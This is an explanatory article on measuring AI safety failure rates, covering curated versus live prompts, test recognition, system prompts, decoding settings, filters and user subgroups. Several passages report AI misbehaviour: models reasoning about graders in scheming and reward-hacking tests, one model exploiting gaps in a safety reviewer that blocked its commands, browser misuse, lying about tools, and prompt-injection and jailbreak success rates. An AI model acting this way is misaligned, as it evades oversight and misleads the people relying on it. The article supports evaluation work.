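Both figures refer to OpenAI's harassment policy, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced them. For the challenging prompts, it checked whether the output was disallowed under the relevant policy. For the representative traffic, it labelled responses automatically and estimated how many "would be marked as potentially violating" the policy. A difference in grading could explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it. Even if half the unsafe labels on the challenging prompts were mistakes, the ratio would still be about 160.

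Grading mistakes affect some of these scores. GPT-5.5 appeared to fail on 13.2% of the challenging prompts about hate, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the result came from requested translations of hateful text, which don't break its rules.

Most of the 320-fold gap presumably comes from the choice of prompts. If the challenging prompts fairly represent one class of difficult requests, and the grading is the same for both rates, that class could make up at most 0.31% of turns, because 0.31% × 17.8% already gives the whole 0.056%. No one could calculate this share from the list of prompts alone, however long it is.

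It is tempting to treat 320 as an exchange rate and divide other curated scores by it. The figures that Williams and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 show why this fails:

| Category | Unsafe on challenging prompts | Unsafe in live traffic, per 100,000 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
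| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

The failure rate for graphic violence is two and a half times the rate for sexual content on the challenging prompts, but in live traffic sexual content failures are eight times as common as graphic violence failures. The ratio of the challenging-prompt rate to the live-traffic rate also changes between models within a category. For harassment, it was about 750 for GPT-5 and about 330 for GPT-5.4.

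OpenAI does use a fixed conversion for one test. Its fairness evaluation checks a model's answers to users with typically male or female names for harmful stereotypes, using more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias. OpenAI says it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as standard traffic, and it divides the result by 10. GPT-5.5 Instant's reported score of 0.0101 therefore corresponds to about 0.10 on the test prompts. Dividing by 10 is better than ignoring the difficulty, but a factor that suits GPT-4o-mini may be wrong for a model that shows bias on different prompts.

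### Why old failures flatter a new model

Suppose an older and a newer model each fail half the time on a tenth of all prompts and never on the rest, and the two tenths don't overlap. Both models have a failure rate of 5%. An evaluator runs the older model once on every prompt and keeps the prompts on which it fails. When both models then answer the kept prompts, the older one fails 50% of the time and the newer one never fails. If the evaluator had kept the prompts on which the newer model failed instead, the results would be reversed.

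More generally, let p_A(x) and p_B(x) be the two models' failure probabilities on a prompt x. If the evaluator keeps each prompt on which model A fails once, the expected failure rates on the kept prompts are

A: mean(p_A²) / mean(p_A)

B: mean(p_A · p_B) / mean(p_A)

where each mean is over the original pool. The two rates are equal if the models have the same weaknesses. The less their weaknesses overlap, the better B looks, even if it is no safer overall.

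The formula also shows why an evaluator should rerun the old model. If A fails with probability 0.1 on every prompt in the pool, it failed on 100% of the kept prompts the first time but will fail on about 10% of them the second time. Comparing B's new results with A's original ones would credit B with an improvement that A would also show if rerun. OpenAI avoids this by including recent versions of its older models in the same table as the new one.

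To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to break earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps show that Astra hadn't simply learned to resist one attacker's style, but the older models are still at a disadvantage because the attacks were aimed at them. A fairer test would also include attacks developed against Astra with the same effort.

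A list of earlier models' failures also leaves out new kinds of failure. For example, a list built from GPT-5's mistakes could not have included GPT-5.1's habit of using its browser as a calculator.

New models sometimes do worse than their predecessors on these prompt sets. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant in two of the eight categories, gore and sexual content. Because the selection tends to favour the newer model, a decline is more worrying than an equally large improvement would be reassuring.

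### Predicting changes in live traffic

Williams and colleagues tested whether curated prompts can predict if a failure rate will rise or fall, even if they estimate the rate itself poorly. The test covered nine categories of unsafe content over three successive model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 of the 27 cases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging prompts predicted the right direction in 7 of these 13, and deployment simulation did so in 12.

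The clearest reversal is in violent wrongdoing. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate in live traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns, while the unsafe share on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Deployment simulation correctly predicted that the live rate would fall.

Both measurements could be accurate. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 turns resemble the challenging prompts. The worse score would then mean only about one more failure per 100,000 turns, and a small improvement on the other 99,950 could easily outweigh it.

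Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, and may have occurred because the list of extremism prompts is too short. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0% on it, so the predicted change was zero each time. The extremism scores below 100% in OpenAI's two GPT-5.5 cards are 98.1%, 94.3% and 92.5%, which would fit 52, 50 and 49 safe responses out of 53. If the list has 53 prompts, a model with no failures on it could still have a failure rate as high as 5.5% on prompts of that kind.

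The live changes in extremism were also small in absolute terms. The rate fell from 2.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 0.8 for GPT-5.2. In samples of about 200,000 replies, that is a drop from roughly four to two, which could easily be chance.

With extremism excluded, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and deployment simulation in 9 of 10. Among the 14 changes smaller than 1.5×, the challenging prompts were right 9 times and the simulation 8 times. Deployment simulation still looks like the better guide to large changes, but its lead is less certain than the 12-to-7 count suggests.

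Williams and colleagues also tried to turn the curated scores into rates. For each category they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales,

log(live rate) = α · log(unsafe share on challenging prompts) + β

using the three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put GPT-5.4's curated score into the formula to predict its live rate. If α is 1, doubling the curated score doubles the predicted rate. The line allows a different conversion for each category, which is much more sensible than dividing everything by 320.

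However, three points are very few for fitting a line with two parameters. For violent wrongdoing, the published figures give an α of about −0.6, so a worse curated score leads to a lower predicted rate. For sexual content, α is about −1, and the fit predicted 53.9 failures per 100,000 turns, while the live rate was 110.2.

A score of zero causes a different problem, because zero has no logarithm, so the researchers again added half a failure to each count. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. The fit predicted a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

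On the score the researchers chose in advance, deployment simulation beat these predictions in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047 for the average difference. The result is not confirmatory, because they found and corrected an error in the challenging-prompt predictions after seeing the live rates. The correction reduced the advantage of their own method, which had previously won in 8 of 9 categories with a p-value of 0.006. About three-quarters of the remaining advantage comes from sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing, the two categories where the fit was strange.

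Fitting the line to more models would improve it, but only if they were all measured the same way. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. A consistent fit therefore requires rerunning the older models on the current prompt list and regrading samples of their live traffic, both with the current grader.

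### Recognising a test and acting on it

Selecting prompts for difficulty makes a curated failure rate too high as an estimate for ordinary use, while a model's awareness of being tested could make the rate too low. In the sorting experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of live or simulated traffic. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

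These percentages measure the model's ability to recognize a test. The researchers asked a separate copy of the model to do this by reading finished transcripts. A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior, just as a student can know that a mathematics paper is an exam and still give the same answers as at home.

To measure something closer to behaviour, the researchers had another copy of GPT-5.2 read the private reasoning the model wrote during the tasks. This monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee the work, and scored from 0 to 100 how much that reasoning affected the model's decisions.

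| Source of the prompts | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Average judged effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% | 0.05 |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 29.1% | 9.5 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% | 50.5 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% | 72.7 |

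The detector recognised nearly all the mathematics problems and nearly all the tests for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge), but the judged effect was about 200 times as large for the scheming tests. A high recognition rate is therefore weak evidence that a particular score is distorted.

An average over many tests can also mislead. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an evaluation in 26.8% of the scheming runs. But well over half of those runs came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the figure was 43.7%. The figure was zero in 8 of the 15 scheming tests.

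The judged effect is GPT-5.2's opinion of its own reasoning and doesn't show what the model would have done outside a test. A direct experiment would give the model the same request with and without the clues and compare the failure rates. For instance, when Kissane and colleagues made their coding audits more realistic, the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

Williams and colleagues didn't include OpenAI's Challenging Prompts in this experiment. Because those prompts come from real conversations, they may be much harder than exam questions for a model to recognise as tests. Invented prompts like those in *AILuminate* or *ROK-FORTRESS* seem easier to recognise, but the experiment didn't include those either.

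### What a random sample would miss

Curated sets are most valuable where ordinary traffic contains too few relevant prompts. Suppose one message in 100,000 asks for help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. A random sample of 200,000 turns would include about two such messages. *ROK-FORTRESS* has 389 prompts on these weapons, and collecting that many at random would take about 39 million turns. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that their own method, when used to simulate one million conversations, is unlikely to produce a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 10%.

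A short list of prompts can also reveal a change that would take a very large sample of traffic to detect. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the unsafe share on the gore prompts rose from 13.3% to 29.7%. A few hundred prompts are enough to show a difference that large. If a live rate rose in the same proportion, from 14 to 31 per 100,000, an evaluator would need roughly 100,000 turns from each model to see the increase clearly.

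OpenAI checks such differences with McNemar's test, which relies on both models answering the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose the new model fails 40 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 15 that the old one failed. The test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each of the 55 disagreements were decided by a coin toss. This can establish that the new model is worse on the list, which is often reason enough to investigate before release.

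Deliberate attackers are another reason to test on more than ordinary traffic. An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random and may need only one success. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on *AILuminate* under standard use, but every model tested became less safe under adversarial prompts. OpenAI reports testing models against 1,810 curated attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. With up to 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company whose agents read untrusted web pages can use that comparison without knowing how common such attacks are.

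A fixed list of attacks soon becomes too easy. In a preliminary study for *AILuminate*, the company PRISM Eval let a program adapt its prompts to the model under test, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one model often worked less well on another. An evaluator who wants to know how well a new model would resist a determined attacker therefore has to develop attacks against that model.

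Sometimes a developer only needs to know that a failure is possible. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent should stop or find a safer way after a safety reviewer blocks its command. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer in 0.3% of runs. A developer can close those gaps without estimating how often they would matter in use. A result of zero is harder to act on, because a model that passes all 300 prompts on a list could still have a failure rate of about 1% on prompts of that kind, and the result doesn't limit its failure rate on attacks that nobody thought to include.

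## Fixing system prompts, decoding settings and other hidden conditions

Logs, public collections, generators and curated lists all supply the user's messages. The response also depends on hidden conditions that aren't in those messages: the system prompt, the decoding settings, how long the model reasons, which tools it can call, and which filters check the reply. A tester who sends representative prompts under the wrong conditions can still get the wrong failure rate. Mismatched conditions were the main cause of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4.

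### Prompts and conditions come in pairs

Let c stand for one complete set of hidden conditions, and p(x, c) for the chance that a response to prompt x fails under those conditions. The failure rate is then

failure rate = Σ D(x, c) · p(x, c)

where the sum runs over every pair of a prompt and a set of conditions. Suppose 80% of a model's traffic runs under a neutral system prompt and fails once in 100,000 turns. The other 20% runs under a role-play prompt and fails 20 times in 100,000. The true rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 in 100,000. A tester who leaves out the role-play application measures 1 in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 4.8.

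Adding the role-play prompt to the test may not be enough, because a role-play application also attracts different users. Suppose the model would fail on 5 in 100,000 of those users' messages under the neutral prompt, and on 4 in 100,000 of ordinary users' messages under the role-play prompt. If a tester included both groups' messages and both system prompts in the right proportions but paired them at random, the measured rate would be 2.9 in 100,000, still well below the true rate of 4.8. The test underestimates the rate because the combination with the highest failure rate, role-play users with the role-play prompt, makes up 20% of the traffic but only 4% of the test.

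A provider can avoid the problem by storing each conversation with the conditions it ran under and sampling the two together. Someone who replays a public collection of conversations usually has to choose the conditions, which are part of the reference distribution just as the prompts are.

### Temperature and the number of tries

Before each token, the model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The decoding settings turn these scores into probabilities. With logits z and temperature T,

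P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer, and the harmful token's logit is 6 lower. At temperature 1, the harmful token's probability is 1 / (1 + e^6), or about 0.25%. At temperature 0.5, the gap doubles to 12 and the probability falls to about 0.0006%. Greedy decoding, usually called temperature 0, always takes the top token, so the probability is zero. A top-p setting of 0.95 also reduces it to zero at temperature 1, because top-p keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, and the refusal token exceeds that by itself.

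A tester who uses greedy decoding will therefore miss this failure in a product that runs at temperature 1. But a low temperature can make other failures more common. If the harmful token's logit is 0.5 higher than the alternative's, its probability is 62% at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding. The effect of temperature on the overall failure rate depends on how many prompts are of each kind.

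Measurements of how temperature affects the failure rate are mixed. In the calibration runs of *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In the main comparison, which used 90 other prompts and temperatures from 0 to 0.8, the rate stayed roughly flat for Gemma and two other models, but fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

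That drop depends largely on what the study counts as a failure. At temperature 0, 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses were gibberish and only 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse, so most of the drop must have come from less gibberish. A tester who counted only harmful answers might have seen no drop.

Greedy decoding doesn't make a model perfectly repeatable, either. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, switched between refusal and compliance across five runs at temperature 0, compared with 12% to 24% at temperature 1. Small differences in how graphics chips round numbers probably cause some of the switching at temperature 0. The judge also causes some, including at least 9 of the 81 switches by one model, Qwen 2.5.

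Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a more dramatic comparison in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which is mainly about a more efficient way to estimate very small failure probabilities. They asked five models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. They took one greedy answer to each question, then 10,000 at temperature 1.

| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
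|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column differs from the greedy column in the number of tries as well as the temperature, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of temperature alone. A question that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples. Llama-3.1-8B could therefore reach 74% even if its average failure rate at temperature 1 were tiny. Comparing the greedy column with the average share of harmful answers among the samples at temperature 1 would isolate the effect of temperature. The 74% figure is relevant to an attacker who can resample thousands of times, but not to a person who asks once.

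### The same message under another system prompt

Several recent experiments keep the user's message fixed and change only the system prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), the largest of these, tested 13 models on the same items under eight families of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. Prompts that emphasised refusing raised the refusal rate from 15.5% to 20.8%, and prompts that emphasised answering raised the compliance rate from 43.0% to 49.0%.

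Gupta and Tanwisuth then separated two reasons why refusals might increase. A model may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. They found mostly the second. If we hold the models' ability to tell the requests apart at roughly its average, their formulas imply these refusal rates:

| System prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
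|---|---|---|
| Emphasises refusing | 82% | 7% |
| Emphasises answering | 74% | 4% |

An evaluator who counts only unsafe answers as failures would prefer the first prompt, and one who counts only needless refusals would prefer the second. The evidence is weaker for the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because each received only 28 to 30 requests and a human checker agreed with the automatic labels on only 72 of 105 responses from the three.

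*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. The three tested models had to infer a harmful goal from information scattered through a long text. Telling them in the system prompt to consider the combined harm made all three safer, but GPT-5.2's refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2.3% to 13.3%.

The effect can be much larger on a specialised task. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied both prompts in a security test and measured recall, the share of true cases that the model caught. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

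| | Neutral user prompt | Security-oriented user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security-oriented system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

With the neutral user prompt, changing the system prompt cut the missed cases from 47.2% to 1.5%, a factor of about 31. Changing the user prompt had an average effect of only 0.9 percentage points, because a gain of 14.6 points under one system prompt nearly cancelled a loss of 12.8 under the other. A tester who tried different user wordings under only one system prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about their effect under the other.

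The length of the conversation can also change the effect of a system prompt. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models told to play fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat, with the same models given no character. At the start of a conversation, the models playing characters answered more unsafe questions and also refused more harmless ones. Over more than 100 rounds, their handling of unsafe questions became more like that of the models without a character. But those dialogues are longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, so most real users would encounter the character near the start, when its effect is strongest.

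"Role-play" is also too broad to count as a single condition. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested 275 roles on one open model, Qwen 3 32B, and found that the rate of harmful answers depended on the role. The model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles moved its internal state a similar distance from its usual assistant character. The figure of 20 in 100,000 in the example above would be an average over many characters, and it would change if users asked for demons more often.

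### When a live product changes

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions. PolitiFact reports that the new ones told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI instead blamed a later update, which it said accidentally brought in outdated instructions on the evening of July 7 that stayed live for 16 hours, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model.

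A tester might have measured Grok's failure rate accurately in June and still had no warning of the incident. The incident also shows how much a failure rate can depend on the period it covers. If traffic is even, 16 hours accounts for 2.2% of a month's traffic, so a fault that made failures 1,000 times as common during those hours would multiply the whole month's rate by about 23.

Faults in decoding can have similar effects even when the instructions stay the same. Anthropic traced complaints about its Claude models in August and September 2025 to three bugs (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted the choice of tokens on some servers. The third was a compiler bug in top-k sampling, which restricts the choice to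 the k most likely tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, so the chip that handles a request is also a hidden condition.

These bugs made answers worse in general, and the reports don't include a rate of unsafe replies. But a bug that makes any kind of failure ten times as common on 16% of requests multiplies the overall rate of that failure by about 2.4.

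Anthropic had more trouble of this kind in spring 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why its tests didn't catch it. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. Three changes had reduced its quality:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Most users kept the default.
- On March 26 it released a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour.
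- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies.

The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. The bug from the second change was hard to reproduce, partly because an unrelated change to how the product displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

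None of the three changes affected the API, so an outside evaluator who tested the same models through the API in April would have missed the problems in Claude Code.

### Reasoning effort

With many models, the user or developer can choose how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. More reasoning doesn't always mean fewer failures. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models on the same 36 difficult routes, in a real-time environment that kept changing while the model was thinking. For one model, Sol, the collision figure was 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at the higher setting. The rise after medium may be chance, since there were only 36 runs per setting, or the model may react later when it thinks for longer.

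The names of reasoning settings don't help with comparisons between companies. In *RT-Safe*, "medium" means the middle of the settings tested for that model, and each company defines its own settings. Two companies' models may therefore do different amounts of reasoning at "medium."

High reasoning effort may make some failures more common in coding agents. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 card that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulations of the company's own coding work. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the model is more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts, which its staff use widely. It has also seen stronger effects when system prompts urge the model to keep going.

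OpenAI doesn't publish separate rates for these conditions, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes. But the explanation is plausible, because an agent that gives up when it lacks a password won't go on to misuse someone else's, and both long reasoning and an instruction to persist make giving up less likely. A company whose developers use low reasoning effort and a plain system prompt might see fewer such actions than OpenAI did. A company that tells its agents never to stop until the job is done should test them with that instruction.

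### Safety filters

A provider may also check replies with separate classifiers and block some of them. If the filters stop a share b(x, c) of the failures on a given prompt, users meet a rate of

Σ D(x, c) · p(x, c) · (1 − b(x, c))

Suppose a model without a filter gives out weapon instructions 10 times in 100,000 turns and invents court cases equally often. If a filter stops 90% of the weapon instructions and none of the invented cases, users see weapon instructions once per 100,000 turns and invented cases 10 times. A forecast for the model alone would show the same rate for both problems.

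OpenAI runs its Challenging Prompts without system-level safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. This is sensible for a developer, since the result still applies if a filter breaks, but the result is less useful to a school that wants to know what its pupils will see. OpenAI's forecasts from representative traffic in the GPT-5.5 card also leave out the filters, and the card doesn't estimate how much the filters would lower the rates.

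A tester also can't always find out b by trying the product once. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra run with classifiers that monitor the model during generation and can interrupt an answer. On ChatGPT, OpenAI further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18, so two people can send the same message to the same model and get different protection. When the cybersecurity filters block a request, OpenAI also offers to retry it on a less capable model, so the reply may not come from the model under test. An evaluator has to decide whether a failure by the less capable model counts.

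### Tools and the state behind them

An agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return. In one case OpenAI described, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for the named virtual machines, didn't find them, and wrongly chose three others. In a test environment that returned the right names, this failure would probably not have happened. A replay therefore needs to reproduce the failed search as well as the user's request.

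An evaluator can't safely connect an unreleased agent to the real systems, because the agent might delete something. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. To test how realistic the simulations were, they showed a separate judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real session and a simulated one with the same beginning, and asked which was real.

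At first the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response to an identical tool call, including temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

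With all four aids, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

The first of these aids is less useful when the new model makes a call that the old model never made, because the original session contains no response to it. This may partly explain why the figure was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 42%. The judge had also changed, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a better judge would lower the figure even if the simulator were as good as before.

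A session can also look real and still produce the wrong failure rate. For example, the simulator might return plausible results but leave out the occasional expired password that can lead an agent to look for another. A more direct check is to replay an old model on its own sessions and compare the resulting rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and found similar rates in each category.

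### How much error comes from the environment

The same kind of replay makes it possible to find out why a forecast went wrong. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT used GPT-5.2's prefixes (5.4 → 5.2). After release, the researchers repeated the simulation with GPT-5.4's own prefixes (5.4 → 5.4). The error in the forecast then splits into two factors:

live rate / rate(5.4 → 5.2) = [live rate / rate(5.4 → 5.4)] × [rate(5.4 → 5.4) / rate(5.4 → 5.2)]

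In the first bracket, the model and the source of the prompts are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the test environment. In the second, the model and the environment are the same and the prompts differ. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast can be exactly right by luck, for example if the environment makes a failure three times too rare and the old prompts make it three times too common.

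The largest forecast errors came mainly from the environment. The worst was for calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool for arithmetic. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the live rate was 35.2, a 21× error. The older prompts account for a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

Calculator hacking had occurred 11.0 times per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2, so the forecast wrongly suggested that OpenAI had nearly eliminated it. The rate instead roughly tripled, so a forecast of no change would have been off by 3.2×.

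Williams and colleagues suspect that the environment errors came mainly from a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in the live product, and they say they have since fixed this. They don't say how the difference affected calculator hacking. Because that behaviour consists of misusing a tool, even a small change in how the browser was offered or described could matter a great deal. However, the same forecast was accurate for lying about tools, with 198 cases predicted and 207 observed per 100,000. An evaluator therefore can't judge every forecast about tools by the result of one.

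Developers can check the environment before release, since the check requires only the old model. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and compared the results with GPT-5.5's live rates. The median error was 1.2× for unsafe content and 1.5× for misalignment. Most of the errors for unsafe content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of the misalignment errors were not.

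Such a check can be used to correct a forecast only if the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally. If the old model fails 20 times per 100,000 in the replay and 30 times in live use, the evaluator would multiply the new model's forecast by 1.5. OpenAI makes a similar assumption when it compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate instead of the old model's live rate. The check is also useful when a forecast is zero. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol found no calculator hacking, which is much more reassuring if an older model known to do it still does it in the same environment.

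### Fix, average or take the worst

An evaluator can deal with hidden conditions in three ways, which give failure rates of 1, 4.8 and 20 in 100,000 in the example with the neutral and role-play prompts. All three rates can be correct.

The simplest approach is to fix the conditions and report them. A bank that runs one chatbot with one system prompt should do this, because it can test the chatbot under the same conditions it uses in practice. The report should include the full system prompt, the temperature and top-p, the effort setting, the tools and whether they were real or simulated, the active filters, and the test dates. Without the dates, a reader can't tell whether the failure rate was measured before or after a change like Anthropic's in March.

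Fixed conditions also suit comparisons between models, but identical conditions aren't always fair. OpenAI deployed earlier models with extra prompting to stop them from overwriting users' work, and trained GPT-5.6 not to need it. Testing GPT-5.6 and an earlier model without the extra prompting shows which is more careful by itself, but a customer choosing between them would rather know how each performs with the prompt it comes with.

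A provider forecasting incidents across all its traffic needs the failure rate averaged over the real mix of conditions. This takes no more samples than a fixed test, because each sampled prompt runs under the conditions it came with. But the mix can change quickly. In the example, if role-play grew from 20% to 50% of traffic, the rate would rise from 4.8 to 10.5 per 100,000 even if the model didn't change. Publishing the rate for each major condition alongside the average lets readers recalculate the average for a different mix.

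The worst case is the right choice when a single failure would be very serious, or when the provider can't control which conditions its customers choose. It has to be the worst case among a stated list of conditions, since developers can write any system prompt. It also takes a lot of sampling, because every condition on the list needs a full sample. Ten system prompts at three levels of effort make 30 combinations, so 100,000 turns for each is 3 million turns in total.

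Picking the highest of many measured rates also makes the worst condition look worse than it is. Suppose 20 conditions all have a true rate of 5 in 100,000, and the evaluator samples 100,000 turns under each. The condition with the most failures will typically show about nine, by chance. The evaluator can remove this bias by rerunning that condition on a fresh sample and reporting only the second result.

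## Estimating failure rates for particular groups of users

An average over all users can hide a group that the model serves badly. Suppose 99% of a product's turns fail 2 times in 100,000, and the remaining 1%, which come from one small group, fail 100 times in 100,000. The overall rate is then

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98 in 100,000

This is close to the majority's rate and hides a fiftyfold difference. In general, if every turn belongs to exactly one group,

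failure rate = Σ w(g) · r(g)

where w(g) is group g's share of the traffic and r(g) is the failure rate on its turns.

The overall failure rate can also fall while the small group's rate rises. If a new model halves the majority's rate to 1 in 100,000 and raises the small group's rate to 150 in 100,000, the overall rate falls to about 2.5 in 100,000.

A random sample of ordinary size won't reliably reveal the problem. Out of 100,000 turns, about 1,000 come from the small group, and there is a 37% chance that none of them fails. Even if exactly one fails, the 95% confidence interval for the group's rate runs from about 2.5 to 560 failures per 100,000 turns.

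### The same answer for different people

Groups can have different failure rates because they send different prompts, because the model responds to them differently, or because the same answer can be safe for one person and harmful to another. For example, "Pay off the smallest debt first" is reasonable advice for someone with a steady income but may be bad for someone about to be evicted over a larger debt.

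Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a user's circumstances affect the safety of advice on health and money. They wrote questions that anyone might ask, based on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and no one to help them. A judge model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a client's profile.

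Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable client, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For clients with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose towards 6, so adding a profile doesn't automatically lower the score. But nobody checked the judge against human experts, and it may lower scores too much when a profile lists hardships. The scores are also averages, so they don't show what share of answers would count as failures.

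Real users often explain their situation, so the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question and collected new answers. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge who didn't see the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and the facts that ordinary users said they would mention, partly because the two lists were nearly the same.

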